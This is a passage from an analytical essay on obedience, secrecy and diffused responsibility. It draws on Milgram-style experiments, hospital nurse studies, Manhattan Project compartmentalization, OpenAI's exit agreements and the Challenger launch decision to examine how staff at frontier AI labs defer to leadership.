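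People who eventually quit had broken the rules less often, in 30.6% of sequences. At least some of the difference may come from timing, because rule-breaking became more common as the learner's protests grew, and those who quit missed the later stages. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that conscientious people are more likely to refuse.

### Testing whether the cause matters

Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, directly tested whether people go further for a cause they respect. Participants saw 30 photographs of groups, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. For each one, they had to choose an insulting word to describe the group, and they could stop at any time. Some participants thought the study would advance neuroscience, while others thought it would advance social science, which people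 tend to regard as less scientific.

In the first study, of 198 postgraduate students, the neuroscience group completed about 23 photographs on average and the social science group about 18. The second study found a smaller difference, 27.5 against 25.8. It recruited 520 people, but Birney and colleagues analyzed only the 396 who clearly understood the task. The effect disappeared when they included everyone. The third study, with 382 people, found no difference. Birney and colleagues suggest that the Covid-19 pandemic had raised people's opinion of social science by then, and participants rated the two fields as equally important. But they still rated neuroscience as the harder science, which was the difference the experiment relied on.

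A fourth study dropped the comparison and asked 306 people what they thought of the research. People who trusted the researchers, or were happy to have taken part, went slightly further in the task. Birney and colleagues report that seeing the study as good science contributed indirectly, through feelings like these. But the overall correlation between how scientific people found the study and how far they went was only 0.01. On this evidence, liking the researchers and the task matters a little, and the prestige of the cause may not matter at all. Nobody got hurt in these experiments either, so they provide little evidence on whether a good cause persuades people to harm someone.

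Grzyb and Dolinski criticize the rest of the evidence too. Some of it comes from a study in which 32 social psychologists and 96 students rated how strongly each version of Milgram's experiment would make a participant identify with the experimenter or with the learner, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts*. Obedience tended to be higher in the versions rated as producing more identification with the experimenter. But Grzyb and Dolinski point out that the psychologists expected participants in the best-known version to identify more with the learner, and that version had one of the highest rates of obedience. One exception doesn't cancel the overall pattern, but this one matters because it involves the result researchers most want to explain. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite an experiment in which people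 obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with commercial marketing research.

Their own experiment tested whether a sense of responsibility reduces obedience. They argued that Milgram's "teacher" was really an examiner, who had taught the learner nothing and had no reason to feel responsible for his mistakes. So they had 40 people in Poland teach the learner pairs of syllables for about eight minutes before testing him, while another 40 only tested him. They stopped the experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons.

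Ninety percent of the examiners pressed every switch, compared with 77.5% of those who had taught the learner first. The difference isn't statistically significant. If teaching made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The teachers needed significantly more prompting, which suggests that they were more reluctant. But Grzyb and Dolinski didn't ask how responsible anyone felt, and the teachers may just have come to like the learner.

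A simpler explanation is that people hate confrontation. Milgram noticed that participants feared seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they stopped. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of versions of his experiment that supports this. An average of 11.25% went to the end in versions where they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, compared with 54.61% in versions where they could not. A dislike of confrontation would explain why so many stopped once the experimenter left the room, and why almost everyone chose mild shocks when the choice was theirs. It explains less well why so few went to the end when the learner was a friend or relative, since they still had to confront the experimenter to stop. Presumably they minded hurting someone they knew much more than being rude.

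None of these theories explains everything, and different people probably had different reasons. The idea that participants wanted to avoid a clash fits the widest range of Milgram's results, and it doesn't require them to have had strong beliefs about science or authority.

### Orders and felt responsibility

In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar (2021) used real shocks, which avoided the question of whether participants believed in them. She recruited 180 people in pairs, who took turns giving and receiving mildly painful shocks. The person giving them sat alone, watched the other's hand on a screen and heard orders over headphones. People gave shocks about 68% of the time under orders and 32% when free to choose.

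Researchers told half of the participants that the experiment would help check some measurements of muscle activity. These participants refused 20.4% of the orders to give a shock, while those given no reason refused 43.3%. A mundane technical purpose therefore about halved the refusals, and a payment of five cents per shock had a similar effect.

Participants who felt more responsible refused more often, although the correlation was modest (0.30). How strongly they identified with the experimenter made no difference. This is some evidence against engaged followership, but the questionnaire measured identification with the experimenter personally, not with science. When Caspar asked 70 people why they had obeyed, 31 mentioned helping science and 31 respect for authority, with some giving both reasons.

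Caspar also summarizes earlier experiments, in which people who followed orders felt less responsible than people who chose freely, and had less empathy for the other person's pain. Orders therefore seem to weaken the feeling of responsibility, but it is less certain that a stronger feeling of responsibility makes people refuse. Those who refuse may describe themselves as responsible because they have just acted that way. Only 27 of about 800 volunteers in the earlier experiments disobeyed at all. Disobedience was much more common in 2021, which again shows how much it depends on the setting.

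Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, used a similar method to compare 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians. The participants lay in a brain scanner and decided after each order whether to shock someone they had just met. The experimenter told them that they didn't have to follow his instructions. Every cadet refused at least once, but the cadets refused less often than the civilians. As in Caspar's experiment, people who felt more responsible refused more often, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

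Military training may have made the cadets more obedient, or the army may attract people who are already more obedient. Participants earned five cents for each shock, but the cadets had to give theirs to a charity of their choice, which may also have made the shocks easier to justify. The cadets' discipline had a benefit too, since five civilians repeatedly gave shocks that nobody had ordered and no cadet did.

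### Nurses and whistleblowers

Milgram's volunteers spent an hour on an unfamiliar task, but *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, tested professionals at work. A man who said he was a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses, one at a time, and asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. None of the nurses knew the doctor or the drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules forbade orders by telephone. Twenty-one nurses set out to give the drug, which was harmless, before an observer stopped them. When Hofling's team described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would refuse.

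About half of the nurses said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the dose was too high. They resemble the engineer who sees only a form that needs a signature. The others noticed and went ahead anyway, perhaps because they assumed the doctor knew more about an unfamiliar drug than they did.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got almost the opposite result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). This time the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, the order came from a doctor they had heard of, and they could talk to colleagues before acting. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose. The rest questioned the order or tried to check it.

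Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so we can't tell from their experiment whether knowledge or conversation made the difference. Nurses may also have become more willing to challenge doctors in the decade between the studies. But the two results together suggest that professionals are much more likely to catch a bad order when they understand the danger themselves and can ask somebody about it, and that they aren't especially obedient by nature.

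Refusing an order is easier than reporting the person who gave it. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange compared the two in *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012). An experimenter at a Dutch university asked 149 students to write an enthusiastic message encouraging friends to join a study of sensory deprivation. He said that earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated, and told the students not to mention this in the message. He then left each student alone in a room with a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee.

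About 77% of participants wrote the message and reported nothing, 14% refused to write it, and 9% reported the study. All of them had a reporting form in front of them and no job to lose. When Bocchiaro and his colleagues described the situation to 138 other students, only 4% thought they would comply, and 65% thought they would report it.

### What applies to an AI lab

These experiments provide less evidence about moral deference than their fame suggests. A participant who trembles, begs the experimenter to check on the learner and then presses the switch is acting against his own view of what is right, not adopting the experimenter's. He resembles the engineer who signs because she is afraid of losing her job, although he fears an unpleasant conversation instead. Other participants relied on the experimenter for facts, because he told anyone who asked that the shocks would cause no permanent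 damage. Those who believed him misjudged the evidence as much as they failed morally.

The largest difference between Milgram's experiment and frontier AI work is how certain the harm is. Milgram's participants heard screams from the next room and could doubt the harm only by doubting the experiment. An engineer working on a new model sees no one being harmed, and perhaps no one ever will be. She may continue because she has weighed the risk and thinks it is small, and she may be right. High compliance in an AI lab is therefore weaker evidence of blind obedience than high compliance in Milgram's experiment.

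Distance from the victim also makes it easier to continue when the danger is real. Full compliance fell from 65% to 40% when Milgram put the learner in the same room, and to 30% when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate. The people a misused model might hurt are further away than any of Milgram's learners, and usually nobody knows who they are. None of these experiments tested what people do when harm is both distant and uncertain. Distance probably makes staff less likely to object, but the size of the effect in an AI lab is unknown.

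Milgram's participants had to decide within seconds while the experimenter watched them. An engineer can go home, talk to a friend, look at the data again and object next week by email, so she should find it easier to refuse than they did. But she also has years of friendships, pay and past decisions to protect, and an hour-long experiment can't measure their effect. Milgram's shocks also rose in small steps, which some psychologists think made it hard for people to stop. Anyone who had just given 150 volts needed a reason to think that 165 was different. Staff at a lab that releases a slightly more capable model every few months are in a similar position, because they have to explain why this release is unacceptable when the last one was fine.

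The findings about peer influence probably apply best to AI labs. Volunteers were more likely to refuse when they saw others refuse, and nurses who could consult one another resisted a bad order. An engineer who believes she is the only one worried about the missing tests is likely to stay quiet, even if half of her team is worried too. A colleague who objects openly, as Leo Gao did over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, may make it easier for others to object even if leadership ignores him. The experiments can't show how much easier, because Milgram had two people refuse and Gao was only one person.

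Disagreement among leaders should have a similar effect, as long as staff know about it. An engineer at OpenAI who hears only that the chief executive has approved a release is like a volunteer with one confident experimenter. If she also hears that the Safety Advisory Group wanted to wait, she is closer to the volunteers who watched two experimenters disagree, most of whom stopped.

Leaders can get people to obey without shouting. The words "Please continue" kept most of Milgram's participants going, and a director who answers a worried message with "thanks, let's keep going", without addressing the worry, may unintentionally have the same effect.

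Labs should also be skeptical of staff surveys about speaking up. Most people who imagined themselves in Milgram's laboratory, on Hofling's ward or in Bocchiaro's study predicted they would resist, but most of those actually there complied. If 65% of a lab's engineers say they would report a dangerous release, the lab has learned how they see themselves but not how many would report it.

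## Secrecy: what staff are allowed to know

The nurses who caught the Valium overdose knew the drug and could ask a colleague about it. An organization can remove both advantages by limiting what its staff may learn and whom they may talk to. These limits may have a good reason, such as keeping a weapon from an enemy, but they still make it harder for staff to judge what they are helping to do.

Staff can't object to a use they have never heard of. If they have doubts, they may not be able to find out whether colleagues share them. And if they know leaders are holding something back, they can assume the missing facts would settle those doubts.

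Staff who work under secrecy aren't always deferring to leadership. Someone who has no idea that her work will go into a weapon hasn't left the decision to anyone, because she doesn't know there is one to make, like the engineer who saw only a form that needed a signature. But someone who knows there is a secret, and carries on because she trusts the people who know it, has deferred to them without knowing what the decision is.

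### Groves's rule

During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb in secret through the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, compartmentalized information. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes his rule, which was to tell people everything their jobs required "and nothing else".

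To apply the rule, security officers organized employees into small teams and forbade them to discuss other teams' work. They divided up blueprints so that nobody could work out the purpose of a whole plant, and told managers to spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

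Groves thought the rule also made people more efficient, because they had to "stick to their knitting". Many scientists disagreed. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American bomb effort, told Congress that compartmentalization had delayed the project by 18 months. The physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful elsewhere, and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, who worked in Chicago, admitted after the war that the Army had needed to be strict, but called the wasted talent and time a "stiff price". These scientists were complaining about slow progress, not about losing their say in how the military would use the bomb.

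### Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos

Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Most workers did not know exactly what their plant was making, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. At one Oak Ridge plant, officials gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Since the officials couldn't explain why secrecy mattered so much, they asked workers to accept it out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

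Several Oak Ridge workers described their jobs in a 1947 radio program. Mary Anne Bufard worked in a laundry, where she held clean uniforms up to an instrument and sent back any that made it click. She didn't find out until after the bombing of Hiroshima that she had been checking for radiation. A manager remembered a man who watched two smokestacks for two months, never saw any smoke because they were air intakes, and quit, convinced that something funny was going on. Workers like these could decide that a job was dull or pointless, but they had no way to ask whether it was right to build the bomb.

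Some people at Oak Ridge knew what the project was for. Howard Gest was a young researcher in a chemistry group that prepared radioactive barium for Los Alamos, where physicists used it to test how the bomb would detonate. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest calls the claim that only a few top people understood the project "ridiculous mythology". He and at least 66 colleagues signed a petition asking the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. The contrast with the plant workers in the same town is probably the clearest effect of secrecy in the project, although the scientists also had more reason to think a president might listen to them.

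Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, had freer rules. Groves originally wanted its scientists in uniform, but gave up after objections from many of the people its director, Robert Oppenheimer, was trying to recruit. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the system Oppenheimer had set up by June 1943. Staff could read any document that would help them work better, and could talk to one another without formal restrictions. They met at a weekly colloquium to discuss technical problems. Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

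Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, calls Oppenheimer's policy an attempt at a middle ground between Groves's rule and the complete openness that most scientists wanted. The policy applied only within Los Alamos. Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, agreed on a list of what information the two laboratories could exchange and who could exchange it. The list excluded military weapons and production schedules. From December 1943, censors also read the personal mail of everyone at Los Alamos.

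### Why Los Alamos protested less than Chicago

Los Alamos scientists knew the most about the bomb, but most of the organized opposition came from Chicago, which had worked on producing plutonium. This suggests that ignorance was not the main reason for silence.

One difference was that the Chicago scientists had more time. Byers notes that Chicago had largely solved its main problems by 1944, while Los Alamos was racing to assemble the bombs. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, said ruefully many years later that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

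Chicago's scientists also had less work left to lose. According to the Department of Energy's *Life at the Met Lab*, Hanford needed little more help from them by the fall of 1944, and in February 1945 Groves restricted their research. By March, every division except the health staff had lost at least a fifth of its employees. Some of the anger in Chicago may therefore have been about the laboratory's decline, although this doesn't weaken the scientists' arguments against the bombing.

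Secrecy rules hindered discussion among the Chicago scientists but did not stop it. The Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but some of the younger scientists held seminars anyway. John Simpson, one of this younger group, recalled that he hadn't known that Szilard, Franck and other senior colleagues were already discussing the same questions. The two groups later worked together, but the rules had kept them from learning sooner that they agreed.

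Scientists at Los Alamos could talk freely, but mostly about how to build the bomb. For *“Always” the target?*, Makhijani (1995) interviewed several surviving scientists, including David Hawkins, an assistant to Oppenheimer and the laboratory's historian. They couldn't recall scientists discussing targets until well into 1945. The colloquium may have discouraged dissent, since people who feel part of the whole project tend to be more committed to it. A lab can share technical results widely and still have very little discussion of what others will do with them.

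Los Alamos staff also trusted Oppenheimer. In *Seven Hours of Reminiscences*, the physicist Edward Teller (1983) recalled showing him a petition from Szilard against using the bomb. Oppenheimer said that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, and that the leaders in Washington were wise people who understood Japanese psychology. Teller remembered feeling mainly relief that he no longer had to act on such a difficult question. Years later he learned that Oppenheimer himself had advised the government to use the bomb shortly before their conversation.

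Teller's letter to Szilard of July 2, 1945 casts doubt on whether this is an example of a scientist assuming that leaders know more. He wrote that he wasn't really convinced by Szilard's objections, and that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing" because it would show the public how terrible the next war would be. Gest cites the historian Martin Sherwin, who found evidence that Teller had never disagreed with Oppenheimer on the subject. Teller may have agreed at the time and later remembered it as deference. The letter isn't completely reliable either, since Teller expected Oppenheimer to see it through the censorship and sent him a copy.

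Teller also believed that secrecy had affected the Scientific Panel, the four physicists who advised on the bomb's use in June 1945. By his account, Compton and Ernest Lawrence preferred a demonstration but, unlike Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, didn't know enough about the bomb's mechanics to judge whether one would work. Teller wasn't on the panel, so this is secondhand, but if he was right, compartmentalization left the two advisers most inclined to disagree less able to argue their case.

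Secrecy explains much of the plant workers' silence, because they knew too little about the work to object to it. It explains much less of the silence at Los Alamos, where work pressure and trust in the director probably mattered more.

### What scientists believed about the target

Many of the project's scientists, especially refugees from Europe, joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that they had thought Germany was the first target until it surrendered in May 1945. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, had thought so too, although he said the belief perhaps faded as Germany neared defeat. Joseph Rotblat, who left the project in December 1944 once he knew Germany was no longer a nuclear threat, said that scientists had never imagined using the bomb against Japan.

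Officials had been considering Japan as a target since at least May 5, 1943. That day the Military Policy Committee, a small group of officers and science administrators who oversaw the project, discussed where to use the first bomb. Most favored a Japanese fleet in the harbor of Truk, in the Pacific. If the bomb failed to explode there, it would sink in deep water, and they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn anything from it. Bethe said he was "amazed" when Makhijani told him about the minutes.

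Makhijani calls this discussion a "blue-sky exercise", because nobody could have known in 1943 when the bomb would be ready or where the Japanese fleet would be. But other evidence suggests that officials expected to use the bomb on Japan. Later in 1943, the project chose the B-29 to carry it, an aircraft the Army never intended for the war in Europe. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against the Japanese, and did not mention Germany. In April 1945, Groves wrote to the secretary of war that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

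This evidence doesn't prove that anyone had firmly ruled out Germany. Groves wrote "always" in his memo when Germany was about to collapse, which made it easy to say. The commander of the Army Air Force also wanted an American plane to carry the bomb, which would favor the B-29 whatever the target. Still, Byers reports that several historians who studied the documents concluded that officials never systematically considered using the bomb in Europe.

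Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left in 1943 if they had known, and concedes that nobody can tell. Probably few would have, because fear of a German bomb was a reason to build an American one wherever the first bomb fell. The Allies would need it to deter or answer a German attack. Few scientists resigned when Germany surrendered and only Japan was left as a target, but by then they had put years into the work, and it would have been easier to leave at the beginning.

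More likely, the argument about Japan would have started earlier. In June 1945, the Chicago scientists sent the government their objections to a surprise attack on Japan, but by then officials had largely made up their minds. If the scientists had known about the Truk discussion, they might have objected two years sooner, when there was still time to change the plan.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

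Engineers at frontier AI labs know what kind of product they are building, so few are in Bufard's position. Some of the most controversial restrictions have instead limited what former employees could say.

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a restrictive exit agreement. It forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars.

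Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling it, but said he hadn't known about the provision. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he called himself "genuinely embarrassed". The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

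Vox then published documents that made the apology less convincing. A letter signed by Kwon gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. Gizmodo reports that Altman and other executives had signed documents that put former employees' equity at risk, and that some people had only a week to decide. Altman may not have read the relevant clause before signing, in which case he didn't know how his own company was silencing its former staff.

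Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It removed non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism, from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from existing clauses, except where the company had promised not to criticize them either. Ordinary confidentiality rules still applied. According to Neowin, one former employee said the documents he signed when he joined still limited what he could say.

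OpenAI may never have carried out the threat, but it could still work if employees believed it. The threat also affected people who stayed. If two members of a safety team resign and say nothing, their colleagues can't tell whether they left because of a dangerous release or for a better job. Milgram's volunteers usually stopped when they saw other people refuse, and an agreement like this keeps staff from seeing that a colleague has refused.

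### Who knows what inside an AI lab

Labs also limit what current employees can learn. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security and was using "tenting", in which only selected people know about a project. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the same tent before discussing it in a shared office. Tenting is much closer to Groves's rule than to Oppenheimer's.

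Anthropic has given staff different levels of access to information about risk. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, the company promised staff with regular clearance a summary of its reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, without the most sensitive details. A smaller group would get nearly complete versions so that they could point out safety problems. An engineer with only the summary could learn that the company considered a model safe enough to release, but she would need to know what the summary left out to challenge that conclusion herself. Otherwise, she would have to trust the smaller group to do it.

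Military work adds government secrets. When OpenAI's models run on the Pentagon's classified network, an employee without a security clearance can't find out how they are used there. Her executives may not know much more. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department used Claude, so an Anthropic engineer who assumed that the company's leaders were watching for abuses would have been mistaken. In such cases, staff who trust their leaders are depending on government officials they have never met to prevent abuses.

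AI engineers have an advantage over the workers at Oak Ridge because much of the relevant information is public. They can try their company's released models, read outside tests, and follow the news. They are most likely to miss unreleased models, private agreements with customers, and warnings from other teams.

### The case for secrecy

The strongest argument for secrecy is that someone could steal a model's weights. A thief could run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company could not withdraw it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND, describes 38 kinds of attack that could expose a model's weights and recommends, among other things, that labs reduce the number of people with access.

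The Manhattan Project shows that insiders can be a real danger. Two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed information about the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, neither knowing that the other was spying. The Department of Energy concludes that the project's security concerns were justified. Oppenheimer's looser rules may have made it easier for the two to learn about work outside their own.

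But Soviet agents also got information from the project's laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, where the rules were stricter. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites an official history that counted more than 1,500 investigations of unauthorized disclosures. Most of the leaks that investigators found came from carelessness or ignorance, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Compartmentalization can limit how much one spy or careless employee gives away, but it can't prevent every leak.

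Some knowledge is dangerous even without the model's weights. If testers find a series of questions that makes a model explain how to produce a lethal virus, publishing the questions and answers would help anyone who wanted to make one, and very few employees need to see them.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy, since they mainly protect the company's profits. A lab that considers itself more careful than its competitors can reply that a leaked training method would help less careful companies catch up. This argument serves the lab's interests, but it could still be true.

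### Security or protection from criticism

A useful test of a secrecy rule is what a thief, a spy or a competitor would gain if employees were free to speak. OpenAI's old exit agreement does very badly on this test. Confidentiality rules already covered the company's secrets, so the ban on criticism mainly stopped former employees from sharing negative opinions, even about widely known facts, while leaving them free to praise the company. Anthropic's 2025 policy was better because the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

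Other measures protect a model without restricting what staff can say. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit, which gives the company a chance to notice. The limit doesn't stop an engineer from telling the whole company that a safety test failed.

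Groves used secrecy for both purposes. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Szilard wanted to publish his petition, but Groves asked for it to be classified secret. Szilard objected that it contained nothing secret. In a passage that Gest quotes, Szilard recalled a letter from an officer who didn't know the reason but assumed that Groves didn't want readers to conclude that there had been "some dissension in the project". The petition stayed classified until 1958.

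The decision not to tell Congress is harder to judge. Wellerstein points out that Germany probably couldn't have stopped the project by learning of it, but Congress could have, by cutting its funding or forcing a public debate. Such a debate would also have revealed the bomb to Germany and Japan, so there was a real security reason for secrecy too. Officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944, when they needed at least $600 million for the next year. In 1945, after Representative Albert Engel threatened to challenge the budget, they let him and four colleagues inspect Oak Ridge. Officials could evidently tell some members of Congress without the enemy finding out.

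People whose decisions are open to criticism have a motive to keep too much secret. Groves ran the Manhattan Project and also controlled what others could learn about it. Executives of AI labs are in a similar position. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, claiming they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the information that would settle the question may be confidential.

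Many cases inside a lab are simpler. The engineer with the unfinished hacking tests could tell her colleagues that half of them haven't run. She wouldn't need to describe the attacks or give anyone access to the weights, so a thief would learn almost nothing. If her company forbids even that, the rule mainly protects her director.

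## How divided work and job roles move responsibility upward

Suppose the engineer does tell her colleagues that half of the hacking tests haven't run. They may all be worried and still do nothing, because none of them thinks it is their job to stop the release. Each can point to someone else who contributed more, since a tester wrote the report, a product manager chose the date, the director approved it and the chief executive read a summary.

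### Many hands, excuses and job roles

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In government, he wrote, so many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. Thompson rejected both answers, because a minister may have known nothing about a decision her staff made in her name, and blaming the whole organization treats an official who objected like one who didn't. He preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

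Dividing work can leave nobody to blame for a bad outcome. Braham and van Hees call it a responsibility void when several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. They call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome, as when a tester hides missing tests and a director rushes the release. But if the tester had good reason to think the director knew about the gap, and the director had good reason to think the test report was complete, there may be a void. Improving the procedure would then help the company more than finding someone to blame.

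The problem of many hands concerns who is responsible, while the psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people come to feel less responsible than they are. His *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) includes displacement and diffusion of responsibility among the ways people play down their part in causing harm. Displacement means treating a harm as the responsibility of the person who gave the order, much as in Milgram's agentic state. Diffusion means spreading responsibility over a group until each member's share feels small. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement* gives "We all said OK" as an example of diffusion. Its example of displacement is a company that claims environmental regulations forced it to hide its violations, so people can displace responsibility onto rules as well as bosses.

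Role morality is the idea that a job can change what the person doing it ought to do. A defense lawyer may argue for a client she believes is guilty, because a fair trial needs someone to do that. She takes full responsibility for defending the client well, but not for the verdict. This is reasonable because there is also a prosecutor, and a jury that will consider the verdict. An engineer makes the same kind of argument when she says that her job was to report the test results and that she did so. Her argument works only if someone else is seriously considering whether to release the model.

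### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried and failed to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

The engineers worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between segments of the boosters. Since 1982, NASA had classified them as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Gas had blown past the first seal in two places during that launch and blackened the grease behind it.

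Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that rubber hardens in the cold. He compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. A hard O-ring would take longer to seal the joint, and by then the second ring might not be able to seal it either. But gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he had no numbers. He could only say that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse.

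Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told officials from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center by telephone that the company advised against launching below 53°F. Marshall managed the boosters. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was "appalled". Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, rejected the reasoning and complained that such a rule might delay the launch until April. Hardy added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. This left the decision with Thiokol, just after NASA, its major customer, had made clear that it wanted to launch.

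Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly showed the photographs of blackened grease again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad. Both gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Without polling the engineers, Lund and three other managers decided to launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

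Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening the company tried to prove that they weren't, and he didn't notice the change until days later. The change was crucial because nobody knew what the O-rings would do at 26°F. When engineers have to prove that a launch is dangerous rather than safe, not knowing becomes a reason to go ahead instead of a reason to wait. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would fail, and in fact five of the six joints held the next day.

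Lund was an engineer, had prepared the recommendation himself, and had defended it to NASA that same evening, so a lack of technical knowledge doesn't explain his change of mind. As an engineer, he had to ask whether the evidence supported a launch in such cold. Mason's remark about hats gave him a manager's role, in which he also had to ask whether the company could justify disappointing its customer. Lund and Mason remembered the managers' discussion as calm and rational, and said that someone had to make a judgment call because the facts were unclear. They were right about that, but how much risk the crew should take was a moral question, and taking on the manager's role did not make Lund any better at answering it.

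Boisjoly believed that management had the right to hear the engineers and then decide. He told the commission that he "felt badly defeated", but also that there was no point in doing more than he had. He accepted his managers' authority but kept his own moral judgment, since he still thought the launch was a mistake. He also followed the rule that staff should speak up before a decision and go along with it afterwards. The rule failed here partly because his objection never reached the people who approved the launch.

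Mulloy telephoned the shuttle program manager, Arnold Aldrich, late that night to tell him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought his own level of management had already resolved the issue. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, later told Mulloy that this was like arguing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off and then not telling the pilot. Aldrich and three other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

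Ignorance therefore explains why nobody at the top of NASA intervened, but not why Thiokol reversed its advice. Thiokol's engineers left the decision to their managers, who gave NASA, their customer, what it wanted, and NASA relied on the managers' signature. Responsibility moved up from the engineers but never reached anyone with the final say.

### How damaged seals became normal

The commission mainly blamed managers. It found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

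The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had learned together, over several years, to accept damage to the O-rings. Each time a shuttle came back with eroded seals, they studied the damage, found reasons to think it was tolerable, and flew again, expecting similar damage the next time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers were mostly following NASA's rules, and the case the engineers made on the evening before the launch looked weak by their own usual standards.

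Much of the commission's own evidence supports her. In July 1985, NASA formally restricted launches because of damage to an O-ring, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger. The booster project didn't classify erosion as an anomaly, so it never produced the reports that would have alerted Aldrich. Later readiness reviews mentioned erosion only as another instance that was no cause for concern. Even Boisjoly said that test results had made him comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

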